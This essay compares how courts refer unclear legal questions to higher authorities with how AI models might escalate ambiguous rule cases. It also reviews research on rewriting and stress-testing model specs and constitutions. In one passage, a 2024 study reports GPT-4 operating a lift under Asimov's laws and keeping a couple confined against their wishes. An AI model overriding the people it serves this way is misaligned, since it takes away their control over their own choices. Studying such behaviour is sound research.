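National courts sent 645 requests to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg in 2025, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The Court of Justice kept 580 and passed the other 65, on subjects such as value added tax and compensation for delayed flights, to the EU's General Court. It took 16.9 months on average to deal with the requests it handled itself, slightly less than in 2024. It closed 561 requests during the year and had 772 waiting at the end. At that rate, it would need more than 16 months to clear the backlog, even with no new requests. It used its urgent procedure in only four cases.

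Countries differ greatly in how often their courts refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Italian courts sent 110 of the 580 requests, half of them in February, and many of the Italian requests concerned what makes a country "safe" for returning asylum seekers. French courts sent 17, one of their lowest totals in 20 years. The Court's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) shows that Austrian courts sent 47, although Austria has less than a seventh of France's population. Ovádek finds in *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union* that courts in longer-standing member states have sent more requests in total, but France is a founding member, so length of membership does not explain its low total. Nor does that total prove that French judges avoid referring questions, because nobody has counted the questions they should have referred.

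### Courts that would rather not ask

The reasons judges give are better evidence of avoidance. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union had its researchers examine how final courts in all 28 of the then member states applied the test for an obvious answer. They found no country whose courts systematically checked the test's conditions. Judges tended to examine whichever conditions supported the conclusion they meant to reach. When they compared language versions, they usually looked at two or three. In a rare exception, Lithuania's Supreme Court checked nearly all the versions, because the Lithuanian text had "and" where the others had "or".

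Some courts found no reasonable doubt although their own judges disagreed about the answer. Greek and British courts usually treated such a split as a reason to refer, but the researchers found more courts that did not, including the supreme courts of Spain and Sweden. Other judges gave reasons that had little to do with clarity. They wanted to avoid delay, or to spare the Court of Justice more work. The UK Supreme Court once declined to wait for Luxembourg because the dispute was urgent, while admitting that the provision was not clear. Some Portuguese decisions took a rule's brevity into account, apparently on the theory that short rules are easier to interpret. ("No vehicles in the park" is five words long.)

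The researchers concluded that judges in a significant number of member states resist making references or hesitate to do so. They worked for the court that national judges were failing to consult, which may have influenced their view, and a judge may have considered the conditions without mentioning them in the judgment. Still, it is hard to explain why a court would call a question obvious when its own judges disagreed about the answer.

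A duty to give reasons may do little to change this. Sweden passed a law imposing one in 2006, partly because critics accused its Supreme Court of systematically failing to refer. Legal scholars whom the researchers cite say Swedish courts remained reluctant both to refer and to explain why they had not. But Courthouse News reports that the Moroccan man's lawyer thinks the 2026 judgment will effectively end standardised reasoning.

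### A thrown rock in Baton Rouge

American federal courts often apply state law, but a federal judge's reading of it does not bind the state's own courts. Forty-eight states let federal courts send, or "certify", a question to the state's highest court. They usually require that the answer could decide the case and that no clear precedent from that court controls the question.

In July 2016 an unidentified person at a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, threw a rock or a piece of concrete that severely injured a police officer. The officer sued the activist DeRay Mckesson, alleging that he had negligently led protesters onto a highway when he should have foreseen violence. A trial judge dismissed the claim. On appeal, two of the three judges on a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that Louisiana law allowed it. The third read state law differently, and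 the full court then split eight to eight on whether to rehear the case. Despite this doubt, the judges had not asked Louisiana's Supreme Court whether state law allowed the claim.

In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal appeals panel should have asked Louisiana's highest court to clarify state law, a step called certifying a question. Mckesson had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected him, but that question mattered only if Louisiana law made him liable, and the panel's reading of that law was "too uncertain a premise". Federal courts don't have to certify a question just because state law is unsettled, and the Supreme Court noted that they seldom do, since it prolongs disputes and makes them more expensive. It made an exception here for two reasons. Louisiana judges decide whether someone owes a duty of care by weighing moral, social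 and economic factors, a choice that belongs to the state's own courts. Their answer might also make it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question.

In *Doe v. Mckesson* (2021), a police officer's lawsuit, the Fifth Circuit sent two questions to the Louisiana Supreme Court. One was whether Louisiana recognises a duty not to negligently bring about someone else's crime. The other was whether an old doctrine that stops professional rescuers from suing over the risks of their job would defeat the officer's claim. The judges had missed the second issue in their earlier decision, and credited the law professor Eugene Volokh with pointing it out on a blog. They promised to follow the answers, and sent their earlier opinion and both sides' arguments with the questions.

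Nine months later, in *Doe v. Mckesson*, Justice Hughes (2022) answered for the Louisiana Supreme Court that the duty exists and the rescuers' doctrine does not block the claim. His opinion quotes the Fifth Circuit's earlier reasoning on the duty and calls it an accurate summary of Louisiana law. One justice dissented, and the chief justice wrote separately that the rescuers' doctrine, which the majority considered abolished, still existed. Two years later, in *Pickard v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Justice Crain (2024) answered certified questions for the same court about Amazon's responsibility for a third party's product, and three colleagues dissented at least in part. The higher authority may find the rule as unclear as the court that asked, but its answer counts because it has the standing to give one.

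In 2023 the Fifth Circuit panel reached the same result as it had before the referral, though a "no" on the question of duty would have ended that claim. The dispute continued, and Mckesson won another ruling, which the Fifth Circuit reversed in March 2026. In *Ford v. McKesson*, Judge Jones (2026) wrote that "eight years of pretrial litigation are enough" and sent the case towards a jury.

That decision led to a dispute over what the state court had settled. Louisiana's judges had assumed that the officer's allegations were true, because no court had yet examined the evidence. But Jones wrote that they had already found the facts sufficient for a jury to conclude that Mckesson's conduct led to the injury. The Fifth Circuit voted ten to six against rehearing the case (*Ford v. Mckesson*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Don Willett objected that the state court could not have assessed the evidence,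 since it had none before it. If Willett is right, the panel used an answer about what a rule means to settle a question of fact.

### Sending doubts to the legislature

France and Prussia once tried a more direct method, in which judges referred their doubts to lawmakers. The French revolutionaries distrusted the old courts and wanted judges to apply laws without shaping them. A statute of August 1790 created the *référé législatif*, which told judges to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. In a second, compulsory version, the legislature had to declare what the law meant if the national court of cassation had overturned two judgments in a case and a third court still ruled the same way.

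Voluntary referral let judges avoid difficult decisions and left the parties waiting for the legislature. It also undermined the separation of powers that it was meant to protect. A legislature that interprets a law during a lawsuit knows which party its interpretation will favor, so it is in effect judging the case, and under a rule announced after the events. Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 instead let the state prosecute judges who refused to decide a case because the law was silent, obscure or incomplete. Compulsory referral lasted longer, but from 1807 courts referred questions to the government rather than the legislature. Reforms in 1828 and 1837 returned the final decision to the courts.

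Prussia's legal code of 1794 required a judge who doubted a law's meaning to consult a law commission without naming the parties, which made favouritism harder. The judge then had to follow the commission's view, though the parties could still appeal as usual. Prussia dropped the requirement in 1798, after it had delayed trials, and left judges to interpret the law themselves.

### Early answers and advisory ones

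Some schemes settle doubt about a rule before there is a dispute. Many tax authorities will tell a taxpayer in advance how they would treat a planned transaction. In the United States, such a ruling protects the taxpayer who asked, if the facts were accurate, but other taxpayers cannot rely on it as precedent. Rulings given privately invite abuse. In 2014, leaked documents showed that Luxembourg's tax office had approved arrangements that let multinational companies pay very little tax, and competitors could not object because they had never seen the rulings.

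Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 2018, lets the highest courts of participating countries ask the European Court of Human Rights for a non-binding opinion on a question of principle in a pending case. France's Court of Cassation made the first request, about the legal status of a mother whose child was born to a surrogate abroad. The European Court answered in about six months, and the French court followed its opinion. An advisory opinion leaves the court that asked responsible for the decision, but it gives other courts less assurance than a binding ruling would that the question is settled.

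### What an escalating system could borrow

The European record suggests that whoever applies a rule should not be the only judge of whether it is unclear. A court that refers a question gives up control of it and waits well over a year, so it has reasons to find the answer obvious. Another court can correct this, as the US Supreme Court did in Mckesson. Constitutional courts in Spain, Slovenia and Slovakia have also asked or even ordered other courts to refer. The town could have an auditor review a sample of the cases its warden decided alone. It could also make some referrals automatic, as France did after repeated conflict between courts. For example, a case would go to the town hall if several models read the rule and still disagree when the question is reworded, even if the final verdict has high confidence.

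A language model could give reasons in almost no time, so the Dutch court's objection about time would not apply. But a model can write a plausible paragraph to justify any decision, and the Swedish experience suggests that a duty to explain does little unless someone enforces it. A warden that had to choose one of the three CILFIT exceptions would be easier to check. If it reports that an earlier ruling settles the bicycle case, an auditor can look up the ruling. If it reports that the answer is obvious, the auditor can show the case to other readers and see whether they agree, instead of relying on the warden's guess about what they would think.

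A provisional answer saves the higher authority work. In Louisiana, for example, the state court could adopt reasoning that had already been written. But when the provisional answer comes from a machine, there is a risk of automation bias. We can't tell from one case whether the Louisiana judges were persuaded by the provisional answer or merely anchored by it. They also had both sides' arguments, and a warden could likewise send the strongest argument for each reading along with its own view.

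An answer is more useful when it binds later cases. A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice binds every national court that faces a similar issue, whereas an American tax ruling helps only the person who asked for it. One binding answer about safe countries could resolve many of the Italian cases. The dispute over McKesson shows that an answer should also state which facts it assumes. If an official answers that "a bicycle is a vehicle" while thinking of an adult riding fast on the main path, the answer could mislead the warden when the next case is a child pushing a bicycle with a flat tyre.

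### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The courts' referral schemes handle few questions. If Meta had referred one in a million of the 100 million enforcement attempts it once made each day, the higher authority would have received 36,500 cases a year, more than 50 times as many as the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg received from national courts in 2025. A platform would therefore have to refer questions shared by many posts instead of individual posts. Courts rarely need to group cases this way.

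Platforms also have less time than courts. A national court can usually pause a lawsuit for 17 months, but a platform must decide whether to leave up a post about next week's election before the question is answered. For most readers, that temporary choice will be the only one that matters. An AI system therefore needs a rule for what happens while a question is pending.

Courts also rely on people who want a referral and can argue for it. Mckesson had lawyers who took his case to the US Supreme Court, and the Moroccan man's lawyer asked for a reference at two levels. Someone whose post a model removes may never learn that the rule was open to another reading. The 2026 European judgment's requirement to give reasons even when nobody has asked for a reference would therefore matter more for a model than for a court. Public decisions also let outsiders spot missed issues. Volokh read the published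 opinion of three federal judges and found an issue they had missed, but no outsider can do this when a model sends its decision only to the user.

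## Rewriting rules after unclear cases are flagged

When the town hall keeps receiving referrals that raise the same doubt, the council can reword the rule instead of answering each one. It would collect the cases readers disagreed about, find the wording they had read differently, revise it, and test the new version on cases not used in drafting it. Suppose bicycles cause most of the referrals and the council changes the rule to "No motor vehicles in the park". Readers will now agree about ordinary bicycles, but they may disagree about electric ones, and the woman in the motorised wheelchair has a weaker case than before. The council would miss both problems if it retested the rule only on ordinary bicycles.

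In August 2023 OpenAI described an early version of this loop for its own moderation policies. Experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons, looked for ambiguous definitions, and clarified them. They repeated this until they were satisfied. OpenAI said the process could cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

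The experts' labels were the standard here, so a better policy was one that let GPT-4 reproduce the experts' existing judgments. This works when experts know what they mean but have written it badly, though it doesn't help when they have no settled view on a case. Later researchers automated more of the loop, and some dropped the experts' labels.

### Rewriting five rules for twelve simulated readers

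*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes a version of this process in which language models both interpret the rules and rewrite them. The experiment used the five rules, out of 56, on which the 12 interpretive strategies disagreed most. For each rule, it used 20 conversations for drafting revisions and another 20 for comparing the drafts, all drawn from those where the strategies' compliance judgments had an entropy of at least 0.9 bits. Qwen2.5-32B judged compliance under all 12 strategies, and a smaller model from the same family wrote the revisions.

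They tried two methods. In the first, they prompted the smaller model with a rule and three contested conversations and had it write ten new versions. The version that caused the least disagreement went into the next round, and they stopped after ten rounds or once the improvement became negligible. In the second, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, using the formula

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording.

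Agreement counts for far more than fidelity to the original text. A completely new text would score 0.8 if all 12 readings agreed on it, while the original would score little more than 0.2 if the readings split almost evenly. The similarity term is also a crude check on meaning because it compares characters. "Vehicles are not allowed" and "Vehicles are now allowed" differ by only one letter but have opposite meanings.

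The researchers then measured disagreement on 5,000 conversations they had kept aside. They also asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. A checker gave 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly, and 0 if unsure. (The averages suggest that some checkers skipped some rules.)

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after | Checkers' average |
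|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Privacy, family, property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right" | contain nothing that "violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize overall threats" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
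| Long-term risks | "minimize long-term risks" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

These drops are large. For the rule on threats to humanity, the drop is roughly equivalent to going from one dissenting strategy in every conversation to one in about every 12 conversations. The researchers trained a single model on all five rules together, and it produced all five revisions.

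An average entropy of 0.016 bits could still include even splits in 80 of the 5,000 conversations. He and colleagues formally state the problem as reducing worst-case disagreement, but both of their methods reduced average disagreement. They also used the same judge model and 12 strategies for drafting and for the final test, so we can't tell whether people or other models would agree more under the new wording.

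Entropy also doesn't show what the readers agreed on. It would be just as low if all 12 strategies found that every response broke the rule. Readers can even agree on how to apply a rule that makes little sense. For example, the prompting method turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The checkers gave this version an average of −0.86 and accepted only one of the method's five revisions, the one on privacy.

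### How the duty to oppose torture shrank

The revision of the torture rule looks much more sensible, but it also changed what the rule requires. The original told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version tells it only to "not promote or condone" torture. (The paper's discussion swaps the two wordings by mistake, but its full list of the original rules confirms this order.)

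Much of the gain in agreement may come from conversations unrelated to torture, like the soup recipe that could pass or fail under the equality rule. A literal reader could say the recipe breaks the original torture rule because it doesn't discourage torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Both readers would pass it under the new wording.

Suppose a user pastes in an approving account of guards beating a prisoner and asks the model to correct the grammar. A model that corrects the grammar without comment breaks the original rule, because it has not discouraged the cruelty. It probably complies with the new rule, unless silence counts as condoning the cruelty, which is a new question on which readers may disagree. The revisions on privacy and free expression similarly replaced a duty to respect something with a ban on violating it.

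Judging by its score, four or five of the seven checkers must have accepted the torture revision, and at least one thought it changed the meaning significantly. All seven checkers accepted another version, which required responses to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. He et al. chose the first version because it had the lowest entropy among the revisions that most checkers accepted.

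The narrower duty may be the better rule, since few people want a condemnation of torture added to a soup recipe. But narrowing it is a decision about how models should behave, and in this experiment it was a by-product of searching for agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent, and they call for human review at the end. A reviewer who sees only the two wordings and the two entropy figures could easily approve the change without noticing that the duty has narrowed. Including the grammar request in the review would make the difference obvious.

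### Writing difficult cases on purpose

A developer can also look for unclear passages before users run into them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They paired the values at random and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers added versions in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values. The result was over 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

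Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a written rule by checking five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole Spec, the request and the response, then labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority label decided the result, and "ambiguous" counted as a failure.

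| Scenarios, 1,000 from each group | At least one of the five models failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a second comparison, all five models broke the Spec in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues summarise the two comparisons by saying that violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagreed, but this figure counts only scenarios in which all five models broke the Spec. They focus on these scenarios because the Spec may leave no way to comply if five very different answers all break it. For example, the Spec asks models to assume that users mean well and also restricts dangerous content. When a request could serve either legitimate research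 or harm, a judge can fault a model both for answering and for refusing.

Disagreement between models is therefore a useful filter for someone revising a rule. All five models failed in about 97 per 1,000 of the most divided scenarios, compared with seven per 1,000 of the least divided. Some of those 97 would not point to a flaw in the wording, though, because five models can all break a clear rule. Counting "ambiguous" as a failure also mixes doubt about the rule with breaches of it. Agreement between the judges had a kappa of only 0.42, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses it read while o3 flagged 35.5 per cent.

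The judges' disagreements may help a drafter more than their verdicts do. In one scenario, a parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it omitted well-established science. The drafter now knows to settle whether the duty to be accurate covers omissions. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the Spec, not from oversights.

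In another scenario, a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused and complied with the Spec, but their responses differed greatly in quality, and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Zhang and colleagues count this as a lack of detail in the Spec. But a rule is not unclear just because it permits several responses, and OpenAI may be content to leave the choice open.

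### What developers tell models to do

A model in the middle of a conversation cannot wait for the next revision of its rules. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructs models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions and to "strive to detect conflicts and ambiguities". It ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override, through instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users, to guidelines that context alone can override. How a model should handle an unclear passage depends on where the ambiguity is.

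| Situation | OpenAI's instruction |
|---|---|
| The user's aim is unclear | Give a robust answer or a safe guess, state assumptions, and ask if appropriate |
| The aim is unclear and the model can take actions | Err on the side of caution and avoid costs that nobody can reverse |
| Instructions of different rank conflict | Follow the higher one |
| Two root rules conflict | Do nothing |
| The application of the Spec itself is unclear | Use the goals in its preamble |

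The last row comes from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's notes on the later revisions mention no change to the other instructions.

Only the first of these instructions involves asking anyone, and that is the user, who can explain a request but has no authority over the Spec. OpenAI also tells models not to let users argue them into reinterpreting a higher-level rule. So when the Spec itself is unclear, the model decides alone what it means, and OpenAI learns of the ambiguity only if testing or a complaint reveals it. Doing nothing when two root rules conflict is at least predictable, but it still has effects.

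Reading rules by their purpose carries a different risk. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a system like OpenAI's needs this kind of reading to work well, but that it has "unfortunate implications" in sufficiently capable models, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He and colleagues tested a similar situation in 2024 by telling GPT-4 that it operated a lift under Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go out during a deadly epidemic, the model kept them shut in, even after the researchers said that 16 hours had passed and one of the passengers was crying. OpenAI tries to prevent this by letting models use its broader goals to interpret the Spec while forbidding them to pursue those goals on their own initiative.

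The one-line rules that He and colleagues rewrote came from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic explains its reasons at greater length in the version it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to interpret an unclear passage in the way that makes the whole document most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's explanations and its views on particular cases. This closely resembles Dworkin's search for the best justification of the settled law, and it has the same weakness, since two careful readers may disagree about which reading is most coherent.

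Both companies treat their texts as unfinished. Anthropic says it expects to revise the constitution, and it asked Claude models for comments on it. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI's list of usual reasons for a change includes "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior", the same signal that He et al. and Zhang et al. measured. OpenAI also publishes test scenarios that check, among other things, whether models interpret the Spec as intended.

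OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. In the first, OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority from "platform" to "root". Zhang and colleagues use the older name, so they apparently tested an earlier version. OpenAI may since have fixed some of the passages they criticised. Outsiders can check such changes because OpenAI keeps the text in a public repository, as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced.

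### When to leave a rule vague

Drafters sometimes choose vague words on purpose. He and colleagues give two reasons from legislation. A vague text can win votes from people who would reject each other's precise versions, and it can adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. The first reason may also apply to AI. In an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a model, and the organisers kept statements that gained enough support across groups of voters. He and colleagues complain that principles such as choosing the "most acceptable" response give a model almost no guidance. People who want opposite things from a chatbot can all vote for that one. (Dong and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution here, since ambiguity did not reliably win over opponents in them.)

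Whether a rule should be vague depends on who will fill in the details later. A legislature can write "reasonable" into a statute because agencies will issue guidance and courts will publish decisions that others can appeal. He and colleagues argue that no comparable institutions exist for training AI models on written principles, so a vague principle is more likely to produce arbitrary results. OpenAI similarly holds that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable, and that its Model Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them". But it does not expect to reduce everything to rules. For some grey areas, such as the extent of the changes a model may make while carrying out a task, it lists considerations to balance.

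Making a rule more precise can also do harm. Suppose again, as in setting the warden's escalation threshold, that an error is four times as bad as a review. If a more precise rule spares the town hall 50 referrals a month but makes the warden wrong in 13 cases a month that would otherwise have come out right, those errors are as bad as 52 reviews, and the town was better off with the vague rule. The errors are harder to see than the drop in referrals, because a warden following a precise but badly drawn rule finds nothing unclear to report.

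### Keeping a record of decided cases

The council could instead leave the rule alone and record its decision about the bicycle. In *Case Law Grounding* (2024), Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang tested this approach with people and with language models. Before deciding a new case, the person or model sees similar past cases and a community's decisions on them. In tests with several groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own judgments better than decisions based on written guidelines.

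A record of past cases works well for vague words, because nobody has to define "vehicle" in a way that fits everything from prams to drones. It also keeps the facts of each decision, which a ruling that "a bicycle is a vehicle" would lose. The hard part is then deciding which past cases are similar to a new one. An electric scooter has a motor like a moped but is light like a bicycle, so a model that retrieves only the moped case will probably decide differently from one that retrieves only the bicycle case.

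OpenAI's Spec already includes a small collection of short examples with acceptable and unacceptable responses, often close to an important boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without demanding an ethical justification. Zhang and colleagues treat this example as a precedent. All five OpenAI models had refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers call the refusal inconsistent with the tobacco example. The comparison can be disputed because, although both requests concern public health, a tobacco company can have an honest business plan, whereas the essay would have to argue for a false claim. A precedent can therefore settle another request about a tobacco company while readers still disagree about whether it applies to the vaccine essay.

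Rewriting a rule makes most sense when the same words are causing many of the flagged cases and someone with authority knows what those words should mean. For a single odd case, or a question on which the council would rather wait and see, recording the decision commits the council to less than rewriting the rule would. If the council does rewrite the rule, it can use its recorded decisions to test the new wording. If "No motor vehicles" would exclude a wheelchair that the council let in last year, the council can find out before anyone is turned away.

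## Whether noticing that a rule is unclear is easier than resolving it

When someone brings a bicycle to the park, the warden could ask whether the town's officials would disagree about allowing it, or what the town hall would decide. The first question sounds easier, because a person can often predict a disagreement without knowing who should win it. If it is easier, a model that interprets rules badly can still be safe to use, since it can send the disputed cases to someone else. But if noticing a dispute is harder than resolving it, the models that most need to escalate cases will be the worst at recognizing which ones to send.

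### Two theses and a stronger claim

Suppose a reader who has the rule, the facts and the background predicts both how competent readers would divide over the case and which answer an authority would give after hearing both sides. Noticing is easier than resolving if the reader comes closer to expert performance on the first prediction than on the second, and harder if the reverse is true.

When people say that a rule is unclear, they sometimes mean that a case is indeterminate, so there is no answer to find. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) points out that a criminal statute with a vague verb will typically produce such cases. Predicting that readers will disagree does not show that a case is indeterminate, because readers also disagree out of ignorance or carelessness.

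### Seeing a dispute without joining it

An American drug law sets a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. One defendant sprayed 50 milligrams of the drug onto blotter paper, and the two together weighed five grams. A reader can see that the five-year minimum depends on whether the paper's weight counts, and can state both readings without knowing how to choose between them.

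The judges in this case found it easier to notice that the statute was ambiguous than to resolve the ambiguity. Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) reports an online debate in which Judge Frank Easterbrook, whose court heard the case, said that every judge on that court and every Supreme Court justice found the statute ambiguous, but that they disagreed about what to do about it. Some used the surrounding text to estimate the most likely meaning, while others considered the practical effects and the principle that doubtful criminal laws should favour the defendant.

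Many first-year law students, by contrast, found the text clear when they read the same problem in a survey. This surprised Easterbrook, since the judges had more context and still found it ambiguous. Litigation and Trial describes the result as less surprising, because looking for rival readings is one of the main things law school teaches. A beginner can therefore answer easily without noticing that the text is open to dispute.

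### What it takes to show that there is no answer

Dworkin thought that when the arguments on each side seem about equal, the modest answer is "I don't know", not "There is no right answer". Saying that Tom's Sunday contract is neither valid nor invalid is a claim about the law, and it needs as much argument as the claim that the contract is valid. A lawyer who says that there is no answer has to show that the competing justifications of the law tie, just as a lawyer who calls the contract valid has to show that one justification beats its rivals. Showing a tie can take finer judgment than showing that one side is stronger.

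This argument doesn't count against a model that only predicts a disagreement. It also applies to someone who insists that an answer exists although nobody can find it, since that claim needs support too. A warden who writes "I can't tell whether the rule settles this" doesn't have to prove that an answer exists or that none does, because the warden has claimed neither.

Another difficulty is that it can be unclear whether a case is unclear, a problem called higher-order vagueness. In a series that runs by tiny steps from a car to a chair pushed by hand, a warden who must sort everything into "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" has to draw one line somewhere among the doubtful cases, while a warden who must identify the doubtful cases has to draw two, one where the doubt begins and one where it ends, and neither has an obvious place.

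Courts meet this problem whenever they apply the usual legal test, under which a text is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. Garner points out in *Ambiguity in Law* that "reasonable" is vague and that the test almost never specifies how much support a second reading needs. Adding a further grade of ambiguity doesn't help. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court observed that "most statutes are ambiguous to some degree" and reserved the benefit of the doubt in criminal cases for "grievous" ambiguity, but a Marquette Law School commentator asks where the line between simple and grievous ambiguity lies. A model can avoid much of this trouble by estimating what share of readers would say yes instead of labelling the case clear or unclear.

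Readers can also miss a rule's second meaning when the first one comes to mind easily. Language Log's *Misreading like a lawyer* quotes Jill Anderson, who argues that lawyers overlook second literal meanings created by verbs such as "intend" and "impersonate", though people handle both meanings without effort in ordinary speech. For example, a by-law against impersonating a park warden might cover only someone who pretends to be a particular warden, or also someone who puts on a home-made uniform and pretends to be a warden, but no particular one. A reader who thinks of only one meaning may still reach the right answer if a court would choose that meaning, but the reader has to think of both to foresee the dispute. GPT-4 Turbo may have missed a second meaning in this way when it gave the same firm answer to every paraphrase in *Gonzales*, the case that divided the judges.

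### Asking students about themselves and about others

Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani included the LSD case in their survey, *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), which asked nearly 1,000 law students whether statutes were unclear. When students were asked whether a statute was ambiguous as applied to the facts, their answers depended heavily on which outcome they wanted. Students with strong preferences were less likely to call the text ambiguous, according to Samaha's summary in *If the Text Is Clear* (2018). The influence of preferences tended to disappear when students were asked instead whether ordinary readers would agree about the meaning.

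Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani suggest that the first question leads people to judge by how sure they feel, which their wishes affect, while the second makes them consider what other people would say. William Eskridge, a scholar of statutory interpretation, objected that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better", which could invite students to say what the law ought to be. Some of the bias may therefore have come from the survey's wording.

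*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011) reports a larger study in which the researchers explicitly told students to set their preferences aside. More than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, read problems based on Supreme Court cases. This time the researchers asked what the statute meant, not whether it was ambiguous. In one problem, a man offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and students had to say whether he had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Each student rated, on a four-point scale, which side they wanted to win and which side's reading was right. Some gave their own view of the right reading, and others judged what ordinary readers of English would think.

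The table shows how much the answer changed, on average, for each one-point change in what the student wanted. A value of 0 would mean that preferences had no effect, and 1 would mean that the answer changed by the same amount as the preference. The last column gives a range because the result varied slightly with the other questions a student had received.

| Problem | The student's own reading | Ordinary readers' reading | Prediction of a court |
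|---|---|---|---|
| Trading a gun for drugs | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts' fees as "attorney's fees" | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Seller unaware that a performer was a minor | 0.48 | 0.17 | Not asked |
| False statements on a security form | 0.66 | 0.32 | Not asked |

In the third problem, when students gave their own reading, the share who chose the defendant's ranged from 16 to 89 per cent, depending on which side they wanted to win. When they judged how ordinary readers would read the text, the range was only 57 to 63 per cent.

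Farnsworth and colleagues conclude that students' preferences still bias their predictions about courts, perhaps because students imagine judges as sensible people who agree with them. But in both problems where students predicted a court's decision, preferences affected the prediction less than half as much as they affected the student's own reading.

These results support the idea that people can think about a dispute without taking a side, but they do not show that people predict disputes well. In the third problem, the students still split about 60 to 40 over what ordinary readers would think. Asking them about other people had removed most of the bias, but much of the uncertainty remained. Farnsworth and colleagues also could not check who was right. The obvious check would be to ask ordinary readers what the statute means, but those readers' own preferences would affect their answers.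 The researchers concluded that what ordinary readers think "only sounds like an empirical question" and is really a thought experiment.

That conclusion suits a judge who wants an unbiased reading of a statute. A warden, however, needs to foresee disputes even when they arise from people's preferences. If half the officials want bicycles in the park and read the rule as allowing them, the warden should predict a split, and the officials' actual votes would show whether that prediction was right.

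### How well judges notice

Justice Kavanaugh complained that judges set different thresholds for clarity, and wrote that "no definitive guide exists" for telling clear language from ambiguous language. Suppose two judges agree that one reading of a statute is 75 per cent likely to be the best. If one judge calls a text clear at 65 per cent and the other only at 90, they will disagree about whether the statute is ambiguous despite agreeing on that likelihood. Noticing that a rule is unclear therefore seems difficult partly because judges have no agreed standard for clarity, and reading the rule more carefully would not give them one.

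The threshold for ambiguity mattered a great deal under the Chevron doctrine, which American courts applied until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Courts enforced a statute if it was clear, but if it was ambiguous they had to defer to any reasonable interpretation by the responsible agency. Judges therefore had a reason to call a statute clear when they disliked the agency's view, because doing so let them choose the answer themselves. Samaha cites the legal scholar Thomas Merrill, who thought the doctrine's tests were flexible enough "to permit virtually any outcome". For the same reason, a count of how often courts found ambiguity would be weak evidence of how well they noticed it.

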